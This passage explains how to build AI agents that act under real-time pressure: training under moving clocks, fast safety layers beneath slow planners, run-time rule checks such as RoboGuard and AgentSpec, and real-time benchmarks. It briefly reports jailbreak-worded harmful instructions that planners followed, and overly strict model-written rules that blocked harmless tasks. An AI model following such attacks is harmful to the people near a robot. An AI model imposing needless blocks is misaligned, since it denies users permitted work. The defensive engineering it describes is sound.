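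In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training a model as if thinking took no time. In a toy task, a small learning program chose among five ways of thinking, with slower ones more accurate, and then had to meet a deadline. One version trained with the clock stopped while it thought. Tested with the clock running, it chose the slowest option in 93.6 per cent of cases, ran out of time in 79 per cent and succeeded in 16 per cent. A version trained with the clock running never missed a deadline and succeeded in 47 per cent.

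They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on difficult maths problems, each with a token budget and an instruction about how urgent it was. The table shows the results for a budget of 1,000 tokens. The models could exceed this budget, so an answer could be correct but late.

| What the training rewarded | Correct and on time | Correct at any length | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
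| No further training | 0% | 41% | 7,554 |
| Correct answers, with a 16,000-token limit | 4% | 78% | 5,120 |
| Correct answers, with an 8,000-token limit | 28% | 79% | 1,892 |
| Correct answers within the requested budget | 73% | 77% | 421 |

Rewarding punctuality cut the reasoning by more than three-quarters compared with the 8,000-token limit and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Much of the longer reasoning was evidently unnecessary for these problems. The model wrote more when it had more time, averaging 1,409 tokens with a budget of 8,000, but its success rate rose only to 78 per cent.

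These budgets are known before the model starts. Nobody can give the hospital agent such a budget, because the time it has depends on when the porter moves the bed. It has to work out from the scene how much longer it can think, and a new image may change the answer.

### Practising in a world that keeps moving

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, for this using two games, Snake and Frogger. In Frogger, a frog has to cross lanes of moving cars. Each game had three training tasks and a fourth that the model never practised. In Frogger, the fourth task was to cross the road and return to the starting square, and in Snake it was to eat numbered food in order.

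The researchers tested the models in worlds that advanced every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens. At 69 tokens a second, 50 tokens take about 0.7 seconds and 400 take about six. These intervals are much closer to the pace of a hospital corridor than to the minutes per move in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. A model that hasn't chosen an action when the world advances can keep reasoning, but it misses that turn.

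Their training method combines three techniques:

- **Real-time practice.** The model plays while the world keeps moving, so it loses reward if it sits in a lane reasoning until a car hits it. It can still reason across several steps when it is safe to do so.
- **New observations during reasoning.** Each time the world advances, the program inserts the new state of the board into the model's unfinished reasoning. Without this, the model would continue reasoning about the old board until it acted.
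- **Rising time pressure.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens per step and speeds up every 40 training updates until the world reaches the target speed after 640. For a target of 50 tokens, the time per step shrinks by about a fifth at each change.

The second technique resembles Wu and colleagues' method of inserting updates, but it also trains the model to use them, rewarding it only if it plays well with them.

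The researchers added the techniques one at a time in Snake. The table gives the share of the available reward that each version earned.

| Training | Practised tasks, 200 tokens | Practised tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| … with new observations | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
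| … and rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice made the largest difference at 50 tokens per step, raising the score on practised tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Inserting observations then helped greatly at 200 tokens but only slightly at 50. This may be because a model trained from the start at 50 tokens learns to act almost immediately, so few new observations arrive while it is reasoning. Increasing the pressure gradually lets the model learn to reason well first. This raised the score at 50 tokens from 0.60 to 0.85, but added only three points on the new task at the same speed. Because the researchers added the techniques in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much the later ones would achieve alone.

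### Hesitating and blundering

Across both games, the full method lost 18 per cent of its reward on practised tasks when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. A model trained in a world that waited for it to act lost at least 97 per cent. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model with truncation, which forced it to act before every step ended, and that model lost 43 per cent.

At 400 tokens per step, trained truncation did about as well as the full method and far better than untrained truncation did with R1, although the games and models differ from those in Wen and colleagues' test. A model trained under a limit learns to fit its reasoning within it, as Qwen3-8B did in the maths experiment.

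The failures in Frogger's unfamiliar task show what truncation cannot do. Schneider and colleagues separated games the model lost by making a bad move from games it lost by failing to move in time. At 50 tokens per step, the outcomes were:

| Training | Won | Lost by a bad move | Lost by not moving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World waits for the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Trained truncation | 24% | 76% | 0% |
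| Full method | 69% | 12% | 19% |

The model from the waiting world reasoned well but too slowly. Truncation removed the delays but led to bad moves, because the model had to decide within 50 tokens even when the frog was in no danger. Its win rate had already fallen from 97 to 28 per cent between 400 and 200 tokens per step, while the full method's fell only from 95 to 92. The full method let the model think longer when the frog was safe and act quickly when it was in danger, which is roughly what Russell and Wefald's rule recommends. The penalty for delay came from the cars rather than from anything programmed into the method.

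Each training schedule ended at the speed of the test, so the researchers seem to have trained a separate model for every speed. The experiment shows that a model can adjust its thinking to the situation on the board, but not that a single model can also detect how fast an unfamiliar environment is changing and adjust to that.

### Why AgileThinker did badly here

AgileThinker lost 60 per cent of its reward on practised tasks as time pressure rose, and it earned far less than the full method throughout. This was not a like-for-like test of the design that had done well in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

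Wen and colleagues had used far larger models and at least 4,000 tokens per step. Here, even in the slowest world, the whole step had only 400 tokens, less than the 500 that had not been enough for the fast model alone in the original experiments.

Schneider and colleagues also started AgileThinker from the model they had trained in a world that waited for it to think, so neither half had practised under time pressure. The two best methods had. The comparison supports their claim that real-time practice matters, but it gives little evidence about whether one model is better than two, because a fast half trained under pressure, or a slow half that received new observations as it reasoned, might have done much better. The two approaches could be combined by training both halves in real time.

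### Reasoning while the input arrives

Time also passes while a model waits for the end of a question. Someone giving the hospital agent spoken instructions might talk for 20 seconds, and an ordinary reasoning model would start reasoning only after they finished. *StreamingThinker* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen3 models to reason about each sentence as it came in. A mask prevents each piece of reasoning from using sentences that have not yet arrived. The program stores the input and the reasoning separately, so it can read and write at the same time.

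When text arrived at the speed of speech, this cut the wait for an answer by more than 60 per cent, at about the same accuracy. The model still needed some time at the end. On school maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter version got 44 per cent right if it answered immediately after the last sentence. With a short round of reasoning about the whole question, it got 87 per cent right and wrote 352 tokens, compared with 88 per cent and 887 tokens for a similarly trained model that waited for the full text.

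Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, achieved something similar without training. They changed how an existing model keeps track of word positions so that it can think, take in new input and write its reply at the same time. The wait for the first word of the reply fell from minutes to five seconds or less, and total delays fell by a factor of up to 12. A cart using such a model could say that it is stopping while still reasoning about the route.

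In StreamingThinker's tests, each new sentence adds to a question that stays the same. A camera feed is harder because a later image can contradict an earlier one, so the model has to drop old conclusions as well as add new ones. Wu and colleagues found that untrained models were bad at this. Schneider and colleagues' results suggest that training helps, at least when the scene is a small board described in text.

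### From games to real tasks

Schneider and colleagues did not test their models outside Frogger and Snake. They cite earlier studies in which reasoning that a model learned from games carried over to other tasks, but the games in those studies did not advance until the player moved. Their own new tasks use the same boards and moves as the training tasks. Reasoning helped on these similar tasks. A model trained to act without reasoning lost 28 per cent of its reward on them, compared with 10 per cent for trained truncation.

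Work outside games covers parts of the problem. Li and colleagues simulated an office assistant writing a long document while urgent emails arrived. When it checked its inbox only after finishing a section or the whole document, it missed 53 per cent of the email deadlines. Checking at fixed intervals reduced that to 44 per cent, and interrupting the writing whenever an email arrived reduced it to 31 per cent. The document was almost as complete in every case. These gains required no training, so some of the benefit of new observations comes from delivering them promptly. But the emails did not change what the document had to contain, so the assistant never had to revise its unfinished work.

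Real tasks also run on clock time, which a model cannot measure by counting tokens because tools and networks add delays. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. With a time limit, they often did much better if the program told them at every turn how long they had left. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was instead a number of turns. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can estimate and control their running time over several hours, notes that timestamps alone are not enough.

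In *Timely Machine* (2026), reinforcement learning with clock-time limits made a model finish more agent tasks on time than imitation training alone. Reinforcement learning without those limits did not teach it comparable strategies. The improvement in accuracy varied with task difficulty. This is the closest evidence that real-time training works on useful tasks, though a deadline fixed at the start is simpler to handle than a corridor full of people.

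Schneider and colleagues point out that raising the time pressure gradually requires control over the speed of the world. A developer can't slow down a real hospital, but could train the cart's model in a simulated corridor where people move slowly at first. The simulator would also have to vary the delay between decisions. The games advanced after a fixed number of tokens, whereas real delays vary, and a model trained only with a steady delay might stop reasoning too late on a slow network.

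## Building a fast safety layer beneath a slow planner

A model that has learned to hurry will still sometimes decide too late, or decide wrongly. A safety layer is a fast component that can block or replace an action to keep the system within stated limits, whatever the planner is doing. Alfred, the robot that delivered a coffeepot in a maze, had a simple one. Gat describes it as a rule that ran all the time, whichever behaviour the sequencer had switched on. Alfred applied the first line that fitted:

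1. After a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while reversing, stop for a few seconds.
3. If there is an obstacle close in front, stop.
4. If there is an obstacle farther ahead, slow down.
5. Otherwise, speed up gradually to the maximum.

The rule works without a plan because each line depends only on current readings and a few seconds of memory, not on where Alfred is going. It also guarded against mistakes in the other behaviours. For example, it could stop the robot if a misleading sonar echo made the wall-following routine steer towards a wall.

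Alfred slowed at the first sign of an obstacle but sped up again only after several clear readings in a row. If reflections hid an obstacle from three readings in ten, and each miss were independent, a robot that trusted every reading would speed up towards the obstacle 30 per cent of the time. A robot that needed five clear readings in a row would do so about one time in 400. Real misses are not independent, because a surface at a bad angle can stay hidden for many readings, but Gat reports that Alfred reliably slowed down in cluttered areas even with a lot of reflection.

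Even on a robot as simple as Alfred, stopping was not always the right response to a collision. Alfred detected collisions from the current in its motors, so the drive was already under strain by the time it detected one. If Alfred had stopped, the motor controller would have worked to hold the speed at zero, which would have kept the strain there, so it backed up instead.

### How far the cart travels before it stops

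A moving machine covers some distance before it reacts and some more while it brakes:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/2b

Here v is the speed, τ the reaction time and b the braking deceleration. Suppose the hospital cart moves at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It then needs 0.56 metres to brake. The distance it travels before braking depends on whether a fast layer or the planner triggers the stop.

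| Reaction time | Stopping distance at 1.5 m/s | Top safe speed with 3 m of clear floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (fast layer) | 0.7 m | 3.3 m/s |
| 1 s | 2.1 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 20 s (quick planner) | 31 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 40 s (the hospital agent) | 61 m | 0.07 m/s |

Better brakes would hardly change the last two rows. With only three metres of visibility, a cart that relied on a 20-second planner to stop it could travel no faster than 15 centimetres a second.

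The formula assumes that the obstacle doesn't move. Someone walking towards the cart at normal speed covers about another metre in the 0.85 seconds the cart takes to react and brake, so the fast layer needs about 1.8 metres instead of 0.7.

### Acting before it is too late

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but no action can prevent the crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep to the limits forever. For the cart and a fixed obstacle, the safe set is the set of states where the clear distance ahead is at least the stopping distance. A safety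 layer has to intervene at the edge of the safe set.

Engineers can build such a layer without knowing how the main controller works. The layer receives the controller's command and the machine's current state. It passes the command through if the machine will remain in the safe set, and otherwise changes or replaces it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the layer gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller. Both points matter for language models, which nobody can verify and which companies replace every few months. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

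### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents the Simplex architecture, designed for industrial plants whose managers were afraid to update their control software. In one example, a plant never adopted a tested improvement because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

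In a Simplex system, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, trusted one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Designers sort the machine's states into operational states, mishap states that cause damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state, such as the distance from a walker to the edge of a cliff.

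Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slower but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not alter them, and a short check tests whether its output is in order. If it isn't, or if the output isn't ready when a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The answer is always right, and it takes at most the length of the timer plus the time for the check and the slow sort. Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting, so it would also hold for a language model.

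The timer has to run out while the fallback can still work. If the cart has ten metres of clear corridor ahead, the planner has about 6.2 seconds before the cart must start braking. A decision that takes 40 seconds will miss that deadline unless the cart slows down first.

A steering command is usually harder to check than a sorted list, so Simplex does not require the command to be correct. It rejects any command that might take the machine out of the recoverable region and accepts all others. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software is new and sophisticated. The aircraft's backup software uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years, and the aircraft should stay within the limits that the backup can handle.

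The design guarantees that the machine stays recoverable whatever the complex controller does. Sha lists three conditions for this guarantee: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and the simple part works correctly despite those faults. A safety check that runs inside the agent's program fails the first two conditions if that program freezes. Sha and colleagues' original design also assumes that the system can observe and control the machine's state. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a later version that drops the requirement for engineers to verify the backup controller in advance and relies on more checking at run time.

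### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the limit

Switching between controllers can be abrupt. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a smoother method with cars in mind. Engineers write a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The layer then allows only commands that satisfy

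dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Well inside the safe set, h is large, so the machine may approach the edge quickly. At the edge h is zero, so dh/dt cannot be negative and the machine cannot get any closer.

Take a cart driving straight at a wall, and let h be the distance left before a safety gap in front of the wall. Driving at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes

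v ≤ αh

With α at 0.5 per second, the cart may drive at up to 1.5 metres a second with three metres left, 0.5 with one metre left, and 0.1 with 20 centimetres left. If the planner requests a constant 1.5 metres a second, the layer leaves the command unchanged until three metres remain, then reduces the speed smoothly. In general, the layer picks the permitted command closest to the one requested. For many machines, finding that command is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

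The method needs fresh readings as much as any other. If the distance reading were 20 seconds old, the cart would pass the three-metre mark at full speed and reach the limit two seconds later, long before the reading showed that the cart was close.

If α is badly chosen, the condition can require harder braking than the cart can manage. With α at 2, the cart may keep its full speed until it has 75 centimetres left, but must then slow down at 3 metres per second squared, and its brakes can manage only 2. The cart could still stop in time, but no command would satisfy the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that engineers can use to rule out such conflicts in advance for one class of machines.

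A barrier can also leave a machine safe but stuck. If the cart's destination is directly behind a parked bed, the planner orders the cart straight towards the bed and the safety layer holds it in front. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points. A higher layer has to choose a way round the bed, as on Alfred.

### Predictive safety filters: keeping a way out

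Finding a function h for a complicated machine can be hard. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid the need for one by computing an escape plan at every step. Their filter uses a model of the machine to look for a short sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the requested command, breaks no limits, and ends in a state already known to be safe. If the requested command can begin such a sequence, the filter passes it unchanged. If no sequence exists, it follows the rest of the escape plan from the last successful search. At the end of that plan, a simple controller keeps the machine in the safe state.

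Suppose the cart is moving at 1.5 metres a second towards a bed, has 80 centimetres of clear floor ahead, and runs the filter every tenth of a second. One more step at full speed would leave 65 centimetres, and the cart needs 56 centimetres to stop, so the filter allows it. Another step would leave only 50, so the filter starts braking, and the cart stops about nine centimetres from the bed.

The known safe state depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues suggest standing still for ground vehicles, circling for aircraft and certain orbits for spacecraft. The state must remain safe for as long as the planner might take. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that if obstacles are moving, the layer must also compare each point of the escape plan with where the obstacles will be when the machine reaches that point.

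### What the guarantees depend on

| Design | What it does | What it guarantees | A typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Switches to a simple controller | The simple controller can still recover | It switches too late |
| Control barrier function | Adjusts the command | h never falls below zero | No command satisfies the condition |
| Predictive safety filter | Passes a command only if an escape plan exists | A path to a safe state remains | The machine drifts off the predicted path |

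All three guarantees are mathematical statements about a model. If the cart's brakes work half as well on a wet floor, stopping from 1.5 metres a second takes 1.3 metres instead of 0.7, and a safety layer designed for a dry floor will start braking more than half a metre too late. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method allows for uncertainty in the model, but guarantees safety only with a chosen probability. They later warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail, and they add a recovery step that steers the machine back towards states where the filter works.

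The layer also needs adequate sensing. It cannot brake for a glass door that its sensors miss, and it has no data on the floor around a corner. Engineers can treat unseen floor as occupied, which limits the cart to speeds at which it can stop within the floor its sensors cover. Finally, the machine must be able to reach a safe state when the planner fails, so the layer has to restrict the machine before a failure occurs.

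### A safety layer for pilots

The US Air Force has used a fast safety layer on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot acts as the slow planner, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

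In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, the aircraft would have crashed before a planner that needed 20 seconds could respond.

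*Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that 98 per cent of those deaths are preventable. The laboratory helped develop the system, and the count of saves leaves out the times when the system failed or intervened needlessly.

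The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed, and the pilot can switch it off. To find out how late the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The developers then set it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

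### Checking at the moment of action

A software agent can check a condition and then act as if it still holds after it has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The agent that bought a ticket after its price had risen to $700 made this error. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on such errors in language model agents.

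The first is *Mind the Gap*, by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), who took 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from an existing test set and examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each. In 56 tasks, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. They then tried three defences on an agent built with GPT-4o.

Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences barely helped, reducing the number of risky plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 25 per cent of the risky sequences in the correct solutions and only 14 per cent in the agent's own plans, because it relied on descriptions of the tools and ignored the context. The third defence fused the two calls into one tool, so the model no longer stopped to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap between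 them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

If a relevant change happened once a minute on average, the shorter gap would reduce the chance of a change during it from 2.8 to about 0.1 per cent. With all three defences, the share of runs containing this kind of error fell from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of only about three tasks out of 66.

Fusing calls works only if ordinary code can make the decision that the model would have made between them. Code can check that a ticket costs at most $600 before buying it, but it can't as easily check that a colleague's latest message hasn't changed the subject before sending a reply. When code can check a condition, the slow model can write it down while planning so that a fast program can test it just before acting.

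The remaining 0.07 seconds disappear only if the system that holds the data checks the condition and makes the change in one step. Many databases can do this, for example by accepting an edit only if the record's version number is still the one the agent read. If the number has changed, the agent gets an error instead of overwriting someone else's work.

### Limits and reversible steps

Some mistakes pass every check, so an agent also needs the equivalent of a speed limit. If it can issue refunds worth at most £50 a minute and a person takes ten minutes to notice that something is wrong, the mistake costs at most £500, plus any refunds already on their way. This has the same form as the stopping distance, with money in place of metres:

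largest loss = rτ + c

where r is the spending limit per minute, τ the time until someone stops the agent, and c the amount that nobody can call back. As with the cart, a slow reaction calls for a low speed. Alfred's asymmetry also carries over, since a program can cut the limit after one failed action and restore it gradually after a run of good ones.

A second possibility is to keep each step reversible long enough to catch a mistake. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, a payment system can reserve money before taking it, and a file store can keep deleted files for 30 days. This corresponds to the predictive filter's rule, because the agent may act only while a way back exists. The way back has to work in practice, so before an agent changes a database, someone should have tested restoring its backup. The way back also has to last longer than the agent's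 slowest check, so a one-minute hold on an email is too short if the review takes two minutes.

### Enforcing rules at run time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing an agent's limits as rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response if the condition holds. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, take a prepared action, or have a language model reconsider.

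The researchers tested the rules on a simulated household robot that received both dangerous and harmless instructions. Without the rules, the robot completed up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. The rules reduced this to zero for all ten types, but also lowered its success on harmless tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. A check took about one millisecond, compared with almost ten seconds for a whole run. But the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards in the test set, so the rules might miss unfamiliar hazards.

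Tests on a code-writing agent give a better idea of false alarms. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run in response to risky instructions. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, or about one in six. Everyday requests would lead to far fewer dangerous programs, so a larger share of the alarms would probably be false.

AgentSpec's check is fast, but some of its responses are slow. If a user takes ten minutes to approve a transfer, the account balance used in the decision is ten minutes old, so the program should test its conditions again after the approval.

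RoboGuard (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*) gives a language model, separate from the planner, a few general rules, such as not harming people, and the robot's current map. The model reasons about what the rules mean in that building and writes precise restrictions, for example that the robot must not drive to where a person is standing. An ordinary program then checks the planner's proposed actions against the restrictions and rejects the plan if they conflict.

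In simulation, the robot's unguarded planner followed 92.3 per cent of harmful instructions that an attacker had worded to get past its safety training. With RoboGuard, it followed 2.3 per cent, and the robot still completed every harmless task. When the researchers gave the same harmful instructions plainly, the planner followed only 1.3 per cent of them even without the guard. Almost all of the gain therefore came from resisting attacks, and the result is weaker evidence that RoboGuard prevents honest mistakes.

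Each RoboGuard check takes one call to the language model and about 4,330 tokens. Leaving out the written reasoning would make the check quicker, but in one set of tests this raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. RoboGuard is therefore suited to reviewing a plan before the robot starts. The robot still needs something like Alfred's rule to respond when a person steps out of a doorway.

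### When there is nowhere safe to stop

A cart can usually stop safely by standing still, but software often has no obvious equivalent. An agent that halts halfway through moving money may have taken it from one account without adding it to the other. Databases prevent this with transactions, which make either all of a group of changes or none of them. Longer jobs need planned stopping points. An agent upgrading 20 servers could upgrade them one at a time and halt only between upgrades, so that every server is left on either the old version or the new one.

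Sometimes doing nothing is the dangerous choice. An overloaded server's backlog keeps growing if the agent freezes, so the fallback has to be an action, such as refusing new requests until the backlog shrinks. The cart can also do harm by stopping, if it is in front of a fire exit or carrying blood for an operation.

The designs above can handle this if engineers define the safe state carefully. If standing in a doorway does not count as safe, a predictive filter will let the cart enter one only if there is room to get out on the other side. The blood is a harder case because waiting and moving both carry a risk. A fast layer can apply a rule people set in advance, such as calling a porter after one minute of waiting, but it cannot weigh the two risks in each new situation.

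### Harms that depend on meaning

Fast checks work best on quantities such as distance, price and speed, but whether an action is harmful often depends on what things are for. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the household robot, and the rules caught about 71 per cent of the dangerous cases. They missed a kettle filled with wine on a stove, because the code did not classify the filled kettle as unsafe to heat. Ravichandran and colleagues found that RoboGuard sometimes had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard's mathematical guarantee is only that the plan obeys the written restrictions, which can be wrong or incomplete.

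The slow language model can judge that a ward is in quarantine and mark it as closed on the map, and the fast layer can then keep the cart out, responding within a tenth of a second. That judgement can go out of date, so the model should attach an expiry time to each restriction. When a restriction expires, the fast layer should keep it in place and query the model again, because dropping it could open the ward too early.

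### When the layer stops the agent too often

The model-written rules were also too strict in places. One banned the robot from pouring anything, so it could not water a plant. Another made a self-driving car brake suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the car's following distance.

If a safety layer wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless actions, an agent has a 36 per cent chance of taking 50 harmless actions without interruption. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the layer catches 95 per cent of those, about one alarm in 22 is genuine. A person who has approved 21 harmless actions is likely to approve the next one without reading it, and so loses the layer's protection, like a pilot who switches off Auto GCAS.

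A false alarm does less harm when the safety layer's response is graded. Alfred slowed down for distant obstacles and stopped only for close ones. An agent could similarly continue with reversible steps while an irreversible one waits for approval. The layer should also tell the planner which action it blocked and which condition failed, so that the planner can replan. Otherwise a model that reasons for 40 seconds may propose the same blocked action every time.

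## Testing an agent in a world that does not wait

Most agent benchmarks use the synchronous environments that Schneider and colleagues describe, which wait for the model to act. This hides a slow-thinking agent's worst faults, because no observation goes stale while the agent reasons, no deadline passes, and the program never needs a default action. An agent that thinks for ten minutes before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves after a tenth of a second.

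Pausing a game while a model responds can even reverse the ranking of two models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol and Jev on six games, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of options, took about half a second. With the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 44 points out of 100 and Jev about 28. With the games running, GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 1.5 and Jev to 13.5.

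The paused score is still useful because it measures how well the agent decides when thinking takes no time. If that score is also low, faster inference will not make the agent perform well.

### Choosing a clock

A test can measure time in seconds or in tokens. Seconds are realistic because they include delays from the network, the server queue and the tools, but results can then vary from day to day with the load on the server.

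Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, used both kinds of clock, as well as a paused one, on 50 web tasks and games. Their token clock delays each action by

Δt = n/κ

where n is the number of tokens the model generates before acting and κ is the number of tokens per simulated second, which they set at 64. A 640-token answer therefore always takes ten simulated seconds. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it removes real differences in speed. Two models designed for live conversation came third and joint fourth out of six when the clock ran in seconds, and fifth and sixth when it ran in tokens. Tokens are the better choice while engineers are comparing versions of an agent, and seconds are better before they deploy it.

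*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) pauses the simulation while the model responds, then moves it forward by however long the response took. This keeps delays realistic without letting a server outage or a rate limit ruin the run.

### Setting up the comparisons

The test should use the same default action as the deployed system. In Pan and colleagues' games the previous command stays in force, while in *Realtime-Bench* the program waits if the model produces no valid action. It also helps to run the test with only the default action and no model. Five of the 13 models in Pan and colleagues' live Snake test had the same score, equivalent to one piece of food in ten games. An unsteered snake may score the same, but only a run without a model would show whether it does.

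A test has to vary time pressure and difficulty separately, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the agent was too slow or that the task was too hard. *Gym-Anything-RT* introduces 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving, and runs the same games at different speeds. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's pass rates at the highest difficulty.

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
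|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

Extra reasoning added 17 points when the game waited and one point when it did not. At very high effort, the pass rate was already 48 per cent with the game slowed by a factor of 16, so most of the loss came from speed.

Each game also has five levels of difficulty. The smaller GPT-6 Luna passed 15 per cent of the easiest live games and 1 per cent of the hardest. A test that used only the hardest level could barely have measured the clock's effect on that model.

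A test of an agent with a fast and a slow part should also run each part alone for comparison, as in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. If the deployed agent can write and run code, the test should allow that too. When GPT-6 Astra was allowed to do this, it wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its live pass rate rose from 9 to 31 per cent.

### What to record

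For every action, the program should record when it took the observation (t₀), when the response arrived (t₁) and when the action took effect (t₂). The last two can differ because a finished decision may have to wait for the game's next step. In one of Pan and colleagues' Snake games, turning left was safe when the model saw the board. But the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the snake moved down a square before turning left into a deadly decoy. An engineer can find such cases by saving the state of the world at t₀ and t₂ and checking whether the action would have been right in each.

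Averages hide the slowest responses. GPT-6.1 Sol's median response in Tetris took 31 seconds, but one in 20 took more than 86.

Each task also needs several runs. In *Realtime-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort succeeded in 18 per cent of its attempts, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 6 per cent of the tasks. An operator who gets one chance at each outage should care more about the second figure.

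Finally, engineers should not tune an agent on the tasks they use for its final score. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it, keeping each new set only if it improved Jev's score on a separate group of tasks. In an obstacle-running game, the first set raised the score on that group from 4 to 47. On ten tasks not used to select the instructions, the score rose from 11 to 25. Across all six games, two rounds of this process raised Jev's average on such unused tasks from 13.5 to 24.2.

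### Signs of each fault

| Fault | Signs in the record | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans for a past state | Actions suit the state at t₀ but not at t₂ | Pause the world and see whether the errors disappear |
| Actions that never arrive | Many default actions, and deadlines that pass during reasoning | Slow the world down, or limit the reasoning |
| Switching between plans | The agent undoes its own recent steps although nothing relevant has changed | Replan less often, or give the planner its previous plan |
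| A safety layer that fires constantly | Many blocked actions, often the same one repeatedly | Check by hand whether the blocked actions were dangerous |

The last fault comes from the planner if most of the blocked actions were dangerous, and from overly strict limits if most were harmless.

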